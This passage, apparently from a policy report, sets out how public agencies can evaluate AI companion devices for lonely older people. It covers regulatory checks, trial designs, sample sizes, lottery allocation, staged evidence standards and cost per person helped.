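| England, if the agency uses the NICE framework | Safeguarding, pilot results, costs against current care, consent process, monitoring plan | A real-world evaluation, if the supplier claims the benefit |
| US federal agency, if the use is high-impact | Test results, impact assessment, internal review, monitoring, human oversight | Metrics or qualitative analysis of the expected benefit |
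| European Union | Whether users know it is a machine, whether it exploits their vulnerability, whether it reads mood from voice or face | None |
| New York | Regular notices that it is not human, referral after suicidal talk | None |
| California | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled, protocol for suicidal talk | None |
| China | Safety assessment, emergency contacts, time reminders, control over data | None |

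A device could pass every check in the table without anyone comparing its users with similar people who did not have one. Evaluators in England might ask for that comparison, but only if they chose to apply the framework strictly. The federal impact assessment compares the device with existing services on paper, before anyone has used it.

Data on human contact are missing too. A supplier in England must state whether the device would replace part of someone's care, but no standard requires the agency to count the person's visits and calls afterwards. China forbids damage to users' real relationships, but a regulator could hardly detect that damage without such a count. China's safety assessment covers how long people use the service, which does not show whether they see less of other people.

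None of the rules requires evidence from someone independent of both the supplier and the agency. The reviewer of a federal impact assessment must not have helped develop the system, but still works for the agency that wants to use it. New York's 95% figure came from the agency running the programme, so requiring this kind of internal review would have made little difference to it.

The rules also barely address what happens when a user's memory fails after the device arrives, and none requires the repeated consent checks described earlier.

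These rules set minimum requirements, and a public buyer can ask for more in its contract. For example, it could make payment for the second hundred devices depend on how the loneliness scores and contact diaries of the first hundred users compare with those of people still on the waiting list.

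## How should a trial of an AI companion be designed?

An agency that ties payment to loneliness scores needs a trial that can separate the companion's effect from other influences on loneliness. The most important design choice is what the comparison group receives, because that determines what the result means.

### What the comparison group receives

| The comparison group gets | What the result shows |
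|---|---|
| Usual care | Whether the whole package, including the installation visit and the helpline, does more than current services |
| A simpler device, such as a radio, a tablet or a scripted speaker | Whether open-ended conversation adds anything to a new gadget |
| Human calls that cost the same | Whether the money would do more good if the agency spent it on people |

Usual care is the right comparison when an agency wants to offer companions to people who would otherwise get nothing new. The agency has to record what usual care includes, because it varies. In South Korea's public care programme for low-income older people living alone, it includes two phone calls and a home visit every week, according to *Feasibility and Preliminary Effects of a Pressure Sensor–Based Exergame*. A companion would probably add less for them than for someone nobody visits.

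The companion and control groups should have the same number of interviews and check-ins, since these can feel like company. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell over a week among people who used a chatbot, but it also fell in the control group. The researchers suggest that participants may have found the daily check-ins caring.

If the comparison group gets a simpler device, both groups have something new. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had one group chat with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, while the other played word games for the same three weeks. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being* matches its groups more closely, giving care home residents the same LOVOT robot in either an active mode or a quiet mode that responds only to touch. Kuta, Novak and colleagues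 (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with assessments alone. An agency could likewise test its companion against a free chatbot on a tablet, and could save much of the money if the free one did as well.

Calls from a person are the hardest comparison for an AI companion to beat. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a University of British Columbia press release, reports a study of 296 first-year students. Each day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

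With about 99 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.4, so the chatbot may have helped a little. Students can make a friend on campus by texting, which a housebound 83-year-old may not be able to do. But without the group that texted a person, the researchers would not have known that this simple alternative worked better than the chatbot.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a trial that an agency could easily misread. It randomised 73 lonely people living alone in and around Tokyo, whose average age of 82 was close to that of New York's clients. One group had a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, for four weeks, and the other had no new service. Loneliness on the 20-question UCLA scale fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it, a difference of 3.1 (confidence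 interval 0.4 to 5.9).

But trained human operators, working in shifts around the clock, read each message and wrote most of what the robot said in conversation. The trial is therefore evidence for human company through a robot, and it supports paying for human callers at least as much as buying an AI companion. Adding a group whose robot used an LLM would have shown whether a machine could do the operators' job.

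### When to ask whether a companion is no worse than a person

An agency that plans to replace check-up calls with a companion needs a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new service is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Finding no significant difference between the two does not rule out that clients will be worse off, because a small trial will often miss a real difference.

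Suppose the agency would accept a companion that leaves people up to 2 points lonelier on the UCLA scale than calls do, and in the trial it leaves them 0.5 points lonelier. If the confidence interval runs from 0.5 points better to 1.5 points worse, the companion passes. If it runs from 1.5 points better to 2.5 points worse, the result is inconclusive, because the companion could still be more than 2 points worse than calls.

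Testing whether a companion is no worse than the calls only makes sense if the calls work, because a companion that is no worse than a useless service may also be useless, as Axelsson (2025) points out in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* had a sound basis for this design, because earlier trials had shown that the therapy it used for comparison was better than usual care.

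The evidence for calls is thinner. Medical Xpress' *Psychological care delivered by phone can help combat loneliness and depression* (2024) reports lasting benefits from eight weekly calls to older people in a large trial, but those calls delivered structured psychological care. Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*, tested something closer to a friendly chat with 240 clients of a Meals on Wheels programme. Both trials took place during the pandemic, when a phone call may have meant more than usual. In the Hong Kong trial, every group received calls, so it cannot show how much a chat helps.

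According to Axelsson, a widespread guideline for setting the margin is to take the lower end of the confidence interval for the established service's benefit over a basic control group, and allow a loss of no more than half of that. This can require a very large trial. The Helsinki nature groups beat usual care by 2.1 points, but the interval started at about 0.3, so the margin would be 0.15 points on a scale where individual changes had a standard deviation of around 8. A trial would need about 45,000 people in each group to show that a companion came within that margin of the nature groups.

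Skipped calls can also bias a non-inferiority trial in the companion's favor. In an ordinary trial of calls against usual care, skipping half the calls makes them look less effective than they are. In a non-inferiority trial, this can make the companion look as good as the calls even if it is worse. The agency should therefore check that the calls take place and report results for everyone it assigned to each service, and separately for those who received it as planned.

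The non-inferiority margin must also be set before the trial starts. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* warns researchers never to relabel an ordinary trial as a non-inferiority trial after it has found no significant difference. Small losses can also add up across successive products. If this year's companion is allowed to be 2 points worse than calls, and next year's 2 points worse than this year's, clients could end up 4 points worse off even though both products passed.

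For most agencies, the better design has three groups, which receive a companion, human calls or usual care. It shows whether the calls work for these clients and how the companion compares with both the calls and usual care.

### How many people a trial needs

The rule of thumb used earlier, 16 divided by the square of the effect size, comes from the standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

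n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²,

where d is the effect size, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Because d is squared, halving the effect size quadruples the number of people.

| Effect size | People per group | People per group if 25% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 128 | 171 |
| 0.25 | 251 | 335 |
| 0.20 | 392 | 523 |

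Satake and colleagues found an improvement in loneliness of 0.35, but mostly in uncontrolled studies, so that figure is probably too optimistic. The Helsinki groups achieved about 0.25. An agency should plan its trial to detect an effect of 0.25 or less, preferably the smallest benefit it would pay for.

Researchers have often expected larger effects than they found. Murayama and Takase planned for a difference of 7 points, based on an earlier trial of PARO, and found 3.1. Tang and colleagues planned the Hong Kong trial for an effect of 0.25 and found 0.11. The trials that Gou and colleagues pooled had between 24 and 142 participants, and even the largest could reliably detect only effects of about 0.47 or more. PlainTrial, which republishes registry data, lists the ElliQ trial at Baycrest as completed, with 54 participants. If its two groups were equal in size, it could reliably detect only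 effects of about 0.76 or more.

The last column of the table uses the 25% loss that *Nature-based social interventions to address loneliness among vulnerable populations* allowed for. The Hong Kong team allowed for 10% over six months but had lost 60.7% by twelve months. Recruiting extra people makes up for lost numbers, but not for one group losing more people than the other. The nature trials tried to limit drop-out by asking people before randomisation whether they could commit to the study, and by keeping in touch with both groups between interviews.

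Recruitment can also be slow, particularly among people with memory problems. *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program*, a pilot with voice assistants for people with early dementia or mild cognitive impairment, randomised 30 people from 145 expressions of interest. At that rate, a trial with 251 people in each group would need about 2,400 expressions of interest.

Some recipients will never use the service. In *Who is left behind*, a study of AI check-in calls, 11.2% of participants did not answer a single call in three months. People with lower incomes or more functional limitations were among those most likely never to answer. Leaving out everyone who never answers would make the service look better than it is and exclude some of the people an agency most wants to reach. If including them lowers the average effect from 0.25 to 0.22 standard deviations, the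 trial needs about 324 people per group instead of 251.

If the analysis adjusts for each person's first loneliness score, the number of participants needed is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between first and last scores. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the number by almost half. It would still be wise to recruit the full number, because the correlation may turn out lower.

### Randomising whole care homes

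Sometimes an agency has to randomise care homes instead of individuals, because residents would share the device or hear it through the wall. People in one home tend to resemble each other, since they have the same staff, meals and activities, so each extra resident adds less information. The number of people needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of residents per home and ICC, the intracluster correlation coefficient, measures how alike people in the same home are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical).

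Adding homes to a trial is usually better than adding residents per home. In the Australian trial of the robotic seal, Moyle and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.068 for agitation as rated by staff. At that value, a trial with 15 residents per home needs 1.95 times as many people as one that randomizes individuals, so 251 people per group becomes about 490, or 33 homes per group. Doubling the residents to 30 per home would reduce this only to 25 homes and would raise the number of residents to about 750 per group.

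The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) for agitation measured on video was zero to three decimal places. The similarity among residents of the same home may therefore have come mainly from how staff filled in the forms. The ICC for loneliness could be higher or lower, so an agency should estimate it in a pilot or assume a cautious value when planning the trial.

### Sharing out scarce devices by lottery

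An agency rarely has enough devices for everyone who wants one, so it can run a good trial cheaply by allocating them by lottery. If New York did this with its roughly 900 devices and 1,800 applicants, it could compare two groups of 900 and detect an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations, or about 0.15 if a quarter of the participants dropped out. None of the trials of talking companions described so far could detect an effect nearly that small.

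The agency is buying the devices anyway, so the additional cost of a trial is the interviews. Three rounds with 1,800 people at $50 per interview would cost $270,000, compared with about $1.5 million for 900 devices over two years. If 3,000 people applied, interviewing all 2,100 who did not get a device would lower the smallest detectable effect to about 0.11 without requiring more devices.

Case managers may object that the neediest applicants should come first. The agency could give devices directly to a few urgent cases and leave them out of the trial. It could also give the loneliest applicants better odds, for example two in three instead of one in three, and compare lottery winners with losers only among applicants who had the same odds. Those who lose should wait a full year before receiving a device, so that the trial can measure twelve-month effects. Most of New York's recipients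 waited longer than that anyway.

### Starting areas in a random order

A service that will eventually reach everyone and needs trained staff in each area is suited to a stepped-wedge trial rather than to randomizing individuals. In a stepped-wedge trial, every area starts without the service, and areas switch to it in a random order.

| Areas | January to March | April to June | July to September | October to December |
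|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Usual care | Companion | Companion | Companion |
| Group 2 | Usual care | Usual care | Companion | Companion |
| Group 3 | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Companion |

Researchers measure loneliness in every area each quarter. They compare areas with and without the companion in the same quarter, and each area's results with its own earlier results. Because more areas have the companion later in the year, the analysis must separate the companion's effect from seasonal change.

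Public bodies often expand services in stages without randomising the order. Asia Business Daily's *LH to Expand Nationwide AI Care Call Service for Elderly Residents* reports that South Korea's public housing corporation tried AI check-in calls with 1,200 older tenants in Incheon and then decided to offer them nationwide. An agency in that position could draw lots to decide which regions start first. If the keenest regions go first, the effects of their enthusiasm may be mistaken for effects of the calls.

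The design has weaknesses. In the table, nobody is still waiting after September, so the longest comparison is six months of the companion against none. There may also be few areas, and they may differ greatly. Where devices are scarce, allocating them by lottery gives clearer evidence.

### When the software changes during the trial

An AI companion, unlike a drug, may change during a trial. *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* describes how CareCall, the Korean telephone service, began in March 2020 as a chatbot that asked about Covid-19 symptoms. Naver added an LLM in November 2021 and a memory of earlier conversations in August 2022. A twelve-month trial that began in January 2022 would have tested the service without this memory for seven months and with it for five.

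A trial should standardise what the AI companion does rather than freeze its software. Freezing the software would keep the trial simpler, but recipients might go without safety fixes, and the agency would learn about a product that the supplier no longer sells. In *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions*, produced for two British research funders, Skivington, Matthews and colleagues (2021) advise researchers to standardise what a service does rather than the exact form it takes. Researchers break the service into components and agree which variations to permit and which to prohibit. In one pilot trial of keyhole surgery, surgeons agreed on the core parts of the operation, and researchers used photographs to check them.

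For a companion, the agreement might look like this.

| Function | The supplier may change | The supplier may not change without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Starts conversations | Topics, wording, voice | How often it speaks unprompted, beyond an agreed range |
| Remembers the user | How the memory works | What it stores and who can see it |
| Encourages human contact | Which activities it suggests | Whether it makes such suggestions at all |
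| Passes on urgent problems | How it detects them | Who receives the alert and how quickly |

The supplier should log the date of every change to the model, its instructions, its memory and its safety filters. After each change, the evaluator should rerun a fixed set of test conversations. If the companion no longer performs an agreed function, the evaluator should treat it as a new product and analyse the periods before and after the change separately. The supplier could also give non-urgent updates to a random half of users a month early. A month is too short to detect a change in loneliness, but long enough to reveal a sudden rise in complaints or hours of use.

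Skivington and colleagues also ask researchers to write down how they expect a service to work. If a companion is supposed to fill empty evenings, its benefit should be largest among people who talk to it in the evening. If it is supposed to get people out of the house, they should record more outings in their contact diaries. If a trial finds less loneliness but no more outings, the agency should stop paying for features that suggest outings.

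### Installers, expectations and novelty

Someone has to install the companion, explain it and come back when it stops working, and a lonely person may value these visits more than the device. The comparison group could therefore have visits of the same length, perhaps to check the phone and the smoke alarm. Staff should log the time they spend on each recipient. If a companion only works with an hour of help a week, that help costs about $150 a month at $35 an hour, twice as much as the robot.

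Participants will always know whether they have a companion, but researchers can avoid telling them what to expect from it. Murayama and Takase's flyers invited people to talk with a robot every day and did not stress loneliness, which may have reduced the pressure to report feeling less lonely.

Interviewers should not know which participants have the companion. In the Barcelona nature trial, interviewers asked participants not to mention their group, and recorded after each interview whether someone had revealed it or they could guess it. If there are two equal groups and interviewers guess correctly about half the time, they probably don't know who is in which group. If they guess much better than that, readers should trust the scores less. Keeping interviewers unaware cannot remove participants' own bias, because loneliness questionnaires record what people say about themselves.

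The trials that Gou and colleagues pooled lasted two to twelve weeks, so most may have measured little more than participants' initial enthusiasm. A trial that will guide the purchase of a companion for years of use needs the twelve-month follow-up described earlier.

### Who runs the trial

Neither the supplier nor the agency should run the trial, because both would like the device to succeed. A university or a public audit body could hold and analyse the data. The supplier would provide devices and logs and could correct factual errors, but could not veto publication. In the Australian PARO trial, a separate university service did the randomisation, and each research assistant worked with only one of the three groups. In the Japanese trial, staff of a company that provided the service handed out the questionnaires when they installed and collected the robots, although the analysts did not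 know who was in which group.

An analyst can also analyse the data with the groups labelled A and B, and write the main conclusions before learning which group had the companion. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

Researchers should register the trial and publish the analysis plan, including the plan for costs, before they enrol anyone. *Protocol for the health economic evaluation of nature-based social prescribing against loneliness* (Papon, Puntscher and colleagues, 2026) ranks its analyses in advance, with quality of life first and the share of people who improved last, so that nobody can lead with whichever result looks best. But the protocol appeared in May 2026, nearly four years after the trials were registered. An agency should publish its own protocol before the first interview.

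### A South Korean trial as a model and a warning

A trial run by Seoul National University gets much of this right. According to ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025), the researchers enrolled 400 participants through four welfare centres. Half the older people were to receive calls from an LLM twice a week for twelve weeks, on top of their usual home visits and phone check-ups, while the rest were to receive only the usual care. A public research foundation pays for the trial. The main outcome is loneliness, but the researchers also measure care workers' workload and burnout, which few trials of companions have done.

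The trial also tests an LLM on the kind of people who would receive it. With 200 people in each group, it could detect an effect size as small as about 0.28. The record lists care workers as participants too. If the 400 include some of them, the groups are smaller and the trial could detect only larger effects.

Other trials should avoid this one's late registration. The researchers enrolled the first participant on 18 April 2025 and the last on 8 August, but did not register the trial until 20 August. Anyone who started the calls in April would have finished them by late July. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that the researchers changed their plans after seeing data, though late registration does not mean that they did. A later copy of the record lists the trial as completed and has no protocol, analysis plan or results attached. The researchers plan to publish by March 2027.

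ISRCTN also labels the trial "double-blind", but the recipients cannot be blinded because they know whether a machine phones them. The last measurement is at twelve weeks, when the calls stop, so the trial cannot show whether any benefit outlasts the novelty. None of the listed outcomes measures recipients' contact with other people.

Even the workload measure is flawed, because the researchers randomised older people within each centre. One care worker could have some clients with AI calls and some without, and her burnout score would reflect both. Randomising workers, with all of a worker's clients in the same group, would solve this but require more participants. With up to 12 clients per worker, as the Korean programme allows, and the PARO trial's intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.068, a trial that needed 251 older people per group would need about 440.

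## What should an agency have to show at each stage?

Before an agency runs a trial, it needs to know that the companion is unlikely to hurt anyone and that people can use and tolerate it in daily life. After the trial, the agency has to notice when the product or its users change. The standard proposed here has four stages, and a companion must pass each before moving to the next.

| Stage | Evidence | Who produces it | Pass mark | On failure |
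|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before any user | Written claim, conversation tests, data and exit plan | Agency writes the claim, outside testers run the conversations, supplier provides the plan | At most one failure in 475 runs of each life-threatening scenario; testers find and delete all test records | No device goes out until the supplier fixes the fault and repeats the tests |
| 2. Pilot with about 40 people for three months | Consent checks, harms log, drop-out, staff time | Agency staff, with an outside clinician reviewing the log | No serious harm the device probably caused; 36 of 40 know in week four that it is a machine and that it records; 28 still want it at the end | Fix the fault and repeat with new people; a second failure ends the purchase |
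| 3. Randomised trial or lottery | Loneliness at six months, human contact, harms, cost | University or public audit body | Confidence interval for loneliness excludes zero; loss of human contact under one hour a week; cost per person helped within a preset limit | Stop buying if the benefit is too small; continue the lottery if the result is unclear |
| 4. Wider use | Yearly public figures, retests after updates | Agency, with outside checks | Harm and contact stay within the earlier limits | Pause new installations; withdraw gradually if the problem persists |

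The numbers are judgements, and another agency could defend different ones, provided it chose them before seeing any results.

### What the standard borrows

Much of this comes from existing rules. The written claim, the cost comparison, the safeguarding checks and the pilot have counterparts in NICE's framework for digital health products. The duty to monitor a system and stop using it if it fails follows the rules for US federal agencies. The rule that a person's objection ends their participation comes from English research law.

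The proposal adds numerical pass marks and requires a comparison group no matter how the supplier describes the product. It also bars agencies from citing a pilot as proof of benefit, whereas NICE lets a pilot site report that a product improved outcomes.

England may soon have a closer model, an evidence framework for social care that the Department of Health and Social Care has commissioned and that is due in spring 2027. The department's *Developing evidence standards for digital technologies in adult social care* (2026) reports that much of the evidence on care technology comes from suppliers, and that buyers often rely on supplier demonstrations or word of mouth. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital care technologies* explains that the new framework will reflect what matters in social care, such as dignity and control, but will not approve individual products. Its examples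 include falls sensors and medication systems but no companions, so a council may still have to decide how much evidence a companion needs.

### Stage 1: before anyone has a device

The agency writes down who the companion is for, what benefit it expects, and what comparison group it will use. For example, it might predict that people over 75 who live alone and score 6 or more on the De Jong Gierveld loneliness scale will be less lonely after six months with the companion than similar people on the waiting list. It also states the smallest benefit that would justify the price, such as a reduction in loneliness of 0.2 standard deviations.

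The agency should write the claim itself, because suppliers adapt their claims to the buyer. In Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington*, Dor Skuler says Intuition Robotics used to measure ElliQ's effect on individuals' quality of life and now has to show health insurers a return on investment. An agency that bought robots to relieve loneliness should not later accept fewer hospital stays as success.

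The conversation tests need a pass mark that good products can meet. A rule of no failures in 300 runs limits the true failure rate to about 1%, but a companion that fails once in 1,000 conversations would break the rule about a quarter of the time. Allowing one failure in 475 runs gives the same 1% limit and rejects that companion only about 8% of the time. Clinicians should still read the failed conversation, in case it reveals a fault the supplier can fix. For less serious harms, a failure rate of one in 20 may be tolerable.

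The exit plan covers what happens if the supplier closes. According to The Star, Jibo, a talking home robot that ElliQ physically resembles, appeared in 2014, won a small but dedicated following and shut down a few years later. An agency could require the supplier to set aside money to keep reminders and video calls working for 90 days after a closure, which would give case managers time to visit everyone and arrange an alternative. The data plan has to name every company that holds recordings or transcripts and give a deadline for deleting them.

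### Stage 2: a small supervised pilot

A pilot of 40 people can reveal common problems. If a problem affects one user in 20, the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%.

Stage 2 has only a 33% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in 100. Passing it does not show that a companion is safe, so the agency has to keep the harms log going in later stages.

Staff should record every fall, distressing conversation, false alarm and complaint, and whether the device contributed. They should also note why people gave up the companion and how long each home visit took. Broadbent and colleagues found that ElliQ programmes need telephone support and technicians who can visit homes, and supplier price lists may leave out the agency's share of that work. The agency should also count the people it had to turn away. Hoodline reports that New York's robots work only in English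 and need stable Wi-Fi, which probably excludes some of the most isolated applicants.

Staff can try the loneliness questionnaire to see how long it takes, but the agency should not publish any change in the scores. With 40 lonely volunteers and no comparison group, the scores would probably improve even if the companion did nothing. A favourable figure is also hard to withdraw once officials have quoted it.

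Washington State went from Stage 2 to Stage 4 of this standard with the ElliQ robot. Fierce Healthcare reports that 95% of participants in a two-county pilot said they felt less lonely, while 43% said they felt safer, less lonely and less anxious because of the robot and its links to family and services. The two figures may come from differently worded questions, but they leave the size of the benefit very unclear. Skuler says the pilot's success led the state to create a payment code for ElliQ. Since March 2026, Washington's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, has covered the robot for eligible people receiving long-term care at home, with no cap on numbers.

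### Stage 3: a trial or a lottery

An agency can run a formal trial, or it can allocate scarce devices by lottery and interview both winners and losers. Either way, it needs a rule for how to act on each kind of result. The table assumes that 0.2 standard deviations is the smallest benefit worth paying for.

| Improvement in loneliness (95% confidence interval) | People per group | What the agency does |
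|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 450 | Moves to Stage 4, if contact, harms and cost are also within limits |
| 0.05 (−0.08 to 0.18) | 450 | Stops buying, because even the top of the interval is below 0.2 |
| 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 160 | Continues the lottery, because the companion may be useless or well worth having |

The agency should also limit the lottery to three years. If the result is still unclear by then, it should stop buying the companions unless another agency's data give a clear answer.

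When a trial fails, people who already have a companion can usually keep it, with technical support, until it breaks. The trial showed that the device does too little on average to justify buying more, but not that taking one from a contented user would do any good.

### Stage 4: wider use

Each year the agency should publish how many people received a companion, how many returned it and why, what the companions cost, including staff time, and what harms occurred. The loneliness and contact figures should include people who stopped using the companion. In its framework, NICE also asks for a way to detect worsening performance in particular groups, which matters for users whose speech or hearing is declining.

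Stopping rules work best when they specify a number. Suppose the agency tolerates one serious harm a year per 1,000 users. At that rate, it would expect 0.83 cases a year among 834 users, and three or more would occur by chance in only about 5% of years. The agency should therefore halt new installations after three cases in a year until an outside reviewer reports. It should do the same after a single death in which the companion may have played a part, because one case can reveal a fault that affects every user.

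An agency has to match the amount of retesting to the size of each software change, because it could not repeat every test after every update. Intuition Robotics updates ElliQ's software every three to four weeks, according to Broadbent and colleagues.

| Change | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | New quiz, bug fix | Supplier reruns a fixed set of test conversations before release |
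| Major | Different LLM, longer memory, more unprompted remarks | Outside testers repeat the Stage 1 conversations; a random tenth of users receive the update a month early |
| New purpose | Screening for depression, alerting clinicians | New written claim, then a new pilot |

The rule for a new purpose follows NICE. Requiring the full conversation tests to be repeated after a change of LLM goes further than NICE and is closer to China's rules on emotional AI services.

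ElliQ has recently changed in both ways. Fierce Healthcare reports that over the past year its maker added LLMs and a "health agent" that assesses fall risk, runs short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, and alerts clinicians when someone's condition seems to have changed. The 2023 surveys of ElliQ users could not cover this medical role. NICE suggests running AI in "silent mode" first, in which the software processes real data but nobody acts on the output. An agency could do this for three months and compare the alerts with what case managers found on their visits.

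Funding should end after three years unless the agency renews it based on the published figures. Until then, the agency can allocate returned devices by lottery, which creates a new comparison group each year at little cost.

### When the demands should be stricter

Agencies should require separate evidence for people with cognitive impairment at every stage. In Stage 1, testers simulate confused users, and any reply in which the device claims to be a person or a relative counts as a life-threatening failure. The Stage 2 pilot consists of short supervised sessions with no stored audio, and it stops for anyone who objects. Stage 3 is a separate trial that compares the companion with something simpler, such as a soft toy, and uses blinded observers to assess people who cannot answer questions. Good results among people with intact memories do not count as evidence for this group. In Stage 4,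 staff repeat the consent checks monthly. Someone who develops dementia after receiving a companion comes under these rules but does not automatically lose the device.

If the agency plans to cut a human service, it should continue the service until a trial shows that the companion is not worse than the service by more than a preset margin. If the result is unclear, the agency can go on allocating companions by lottery where nobody loses anything, but it should keep a team of callers who would otherwise lose their jobs. It should also keep the budget for the callers for a year after any switch, because rebuilding a team is slow.

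An agency can cut care without formally deciding to, by leaving vacancies unfilled or approving fewer hours for new clients. Washington provides ElliQ alongside in-home care, and Fierce Healthcare describes the robot as a way to ease the strain of a carer shortage. The state should therefore compare approved and delivered care hours for people with and without the robot.

### What it costs to make one person less lonely

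The most useful cost figure is the cost per additional person who becomes meaningfully less lonely. An agency can calculate it by dividing the extra cost per recipient by the extra share of recipients who improve by at least two points, an illustrative threshold, on the De Jong Gierveld loneliness scale.

| | Companion | Weekly half-hour call |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person per year, including staff time | $1,000 | $1,100 |
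| Improved by two points or more | 30% | 34% |
| Improved with usual care | 20% | 20% |
| Additional people helped per 100 | 10 | 14 |
| Cost per additional person helped | $10,000 | about $7,900 |

If the agency ignored the comparison group, it would divide $1,000 by 30% and report a cost of $3,333 per person helped. Dividing New York's $840 a year by its 95% figure gives about $880, which looks inexpensive.

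With 300 people in each group, the interval around the companion's 10 additional people runs from about 3 to 17, so the cost per person helped could be from about $5,900 to $32,000. The gap between the companion and the calls could easily be due to chance, so an agency with this result could reasonably let clients choose between the two. If it cannot find callers, it has to decide how much to pay for one fewer lonely person, but Papon and colleagues note in their protocol for the European nature trials that nobody has established a cost-effectiveness threshold for loneliness.

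That protocol counts people as improved if they reach the two-point mark at least once in twelve months. An agency should count only those who reach it at a date fixed in advance, because each extra interview is another chance to reach the mark by luck. If 19% of people reached it by luck at each of three interviews, and each person's results were unrelated, 47% would reach it at least once. In practice, a person's results would be related, so the figure would be lower than 47% but still above 19%.

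The protocol's other measure, the loneliness-free day, avoids the cut-off. A day with a score of 0 to 2 counts as 1, a day with a score of 9 or more counts as 0, and scores in between count proportionally. Within that range, a one-point improvement that lasts a year adds 365 ÷ 7, or about 52, loneliness-free days. The measure therefore counts small gains and reflects how long they last, so an effect that fades after three months adds far fewer days than one that lasts a year.

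Services delivered by people can also do badly on these measures. In Barcelona, the outdoor groups cost €186 more per person than signposting. Papon and colleagues counted 22 people in the groups and 17 in signposting who went from lonely to not lonely within three months. Scores were available for 130 and 103 people, so the rates were 16.9% and 16.5%, and the extra cost was about €44,000 per additional person no longer lonely. The difference in rates is too small for that figure to mean much, but an official who demanded a low figure from a robot would have to turn down these groups as well.

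### When waiting is worth it

The value of information is what an agency can expect to gain by learning more before it decides. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that it is considering 2,000 companions for five years at $1,000 a year each. It judges the benefit to be worth $2,500 per person per year if they work and nothing if they don't, and it thinks the chances are even. If it buys them all now, the expected gain over 10,000 person-years is

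10,000 × (0.5 × $2,500 − $1,000) = $2.5 million.

Alternatively, it gives 1,000 people companions by lottery in the first year, spends $300,000 on interviews, and buys all 2,000 for the other four years only if they work. The expected gain is then

1,000 × $250 + 0.5 × 8,000 × $1,500 − $300,000 = $5.95 million.

The lottery is worth about $3.4 million more, because in the half of cases where the companions have no effect, the agency avoids spending $8 million on them. These figures hold only if the trial gives the right answer, so a real trial would be worth somewhat less.

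In this example, buying at once is better than waiting if the agency is more than about 83% sure that the companions work, because the lottery leaves 1,000 people without one for a year. The evidence doesn't yet justify that much confidence. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes an encouraging two-month study in which 30 older people living alone had an AI care robot and 30 did not. Changes in loneliness, isolation and depression differed significantly between the two groups. But the study was small and short, the review found other robot studies less positive, and the pooled trials are compatible with almost any effect.

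The evidence an agency needs also depends on the size of the purchase and how easily it can be reversed. Twenty companions would cost $20,000 for one year, so a $300,000 trial would not make sense. Cancelling is hard in practice because people become attached to the companions, staff leave, and some people defend the budget. If the agency could lease companions by the month and nobody minded giving them back, it could start with everyone and cancel later, but it would still need a comparison group to know when to cancel.

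### Objections to asking for this much

Loneliness is urgent, especially in old age. When Fry asked why New York did not use humans, Greg Olsen replied that he could not "snap my fingers and make somebody show up at Mrs. Jones' house". He is right that carers are scarce, and their low pay helps explain why. The median wage for direct care workers was $15.43 an hour in 2023. But a lottery delays nobody when there are fewer devices than applicants. Urgency is a good reason to finish Stage 1 in weeks and begin the lottery early. It is also a reason to consider phone calls, which require no travel. The programme's budget would buy a weekly call for roughly as many people as have a robot.

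Maudsley BRC describes a NICE programme, begun in 2022, that gives patients earlier access to promising technologies. *NICE offers conditional endorsement for eight apps for asthma* (McCarty, 2026) reports that the apps' suppliers have three years to produce enough evidence for full endorsement. An agency could give companions conditional early access in the same way, but it should choose by lottery who gets one during the three years. If everyone who wants a companion gets one, there will be nobody to compare them with at the end.

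ElliQ may well pose little danger to people with good memories, and Intuition Robotics has reduced one risk by not letting the robot handle payments or banking information. A low risk justifies a shorter pilot and fewer test scenarios, but it doesn't change what an agency should require at Stage 3, which is mainly about benefit. A harmless device that doesn't relieve loneliness still uses money that could have paid for something that does.

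Because AI companions change quickly, agencies have reason to keep a small lottery running permanently, so that the evidence is never more than a year or so old. A twelve-month trial of ElliQ would span more than a dozen updates, and a supplier could always reply that a disappointing result concerned an old version. Every other kind of evidence, including the surveys that suppliers cite, goes out of date just as quickly.

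Agencies should not stop competent adults from leasing a robot with their own money. If people simply enjoy a companion, an agency could also offer it as an amenity, like large-print library books, provided the agency stops claiming that it reduces loneliness or saves Medicare money. But people's satisfaction with a free robot doesn't reliably show that they would choose it over other help. To test this, the agency could offer each person $70 a month to spend on a robot, a weekly call or taxis to the senior centre. If most people chose the robot after trying the alternatives, that would be a reasonable argument for offering it.

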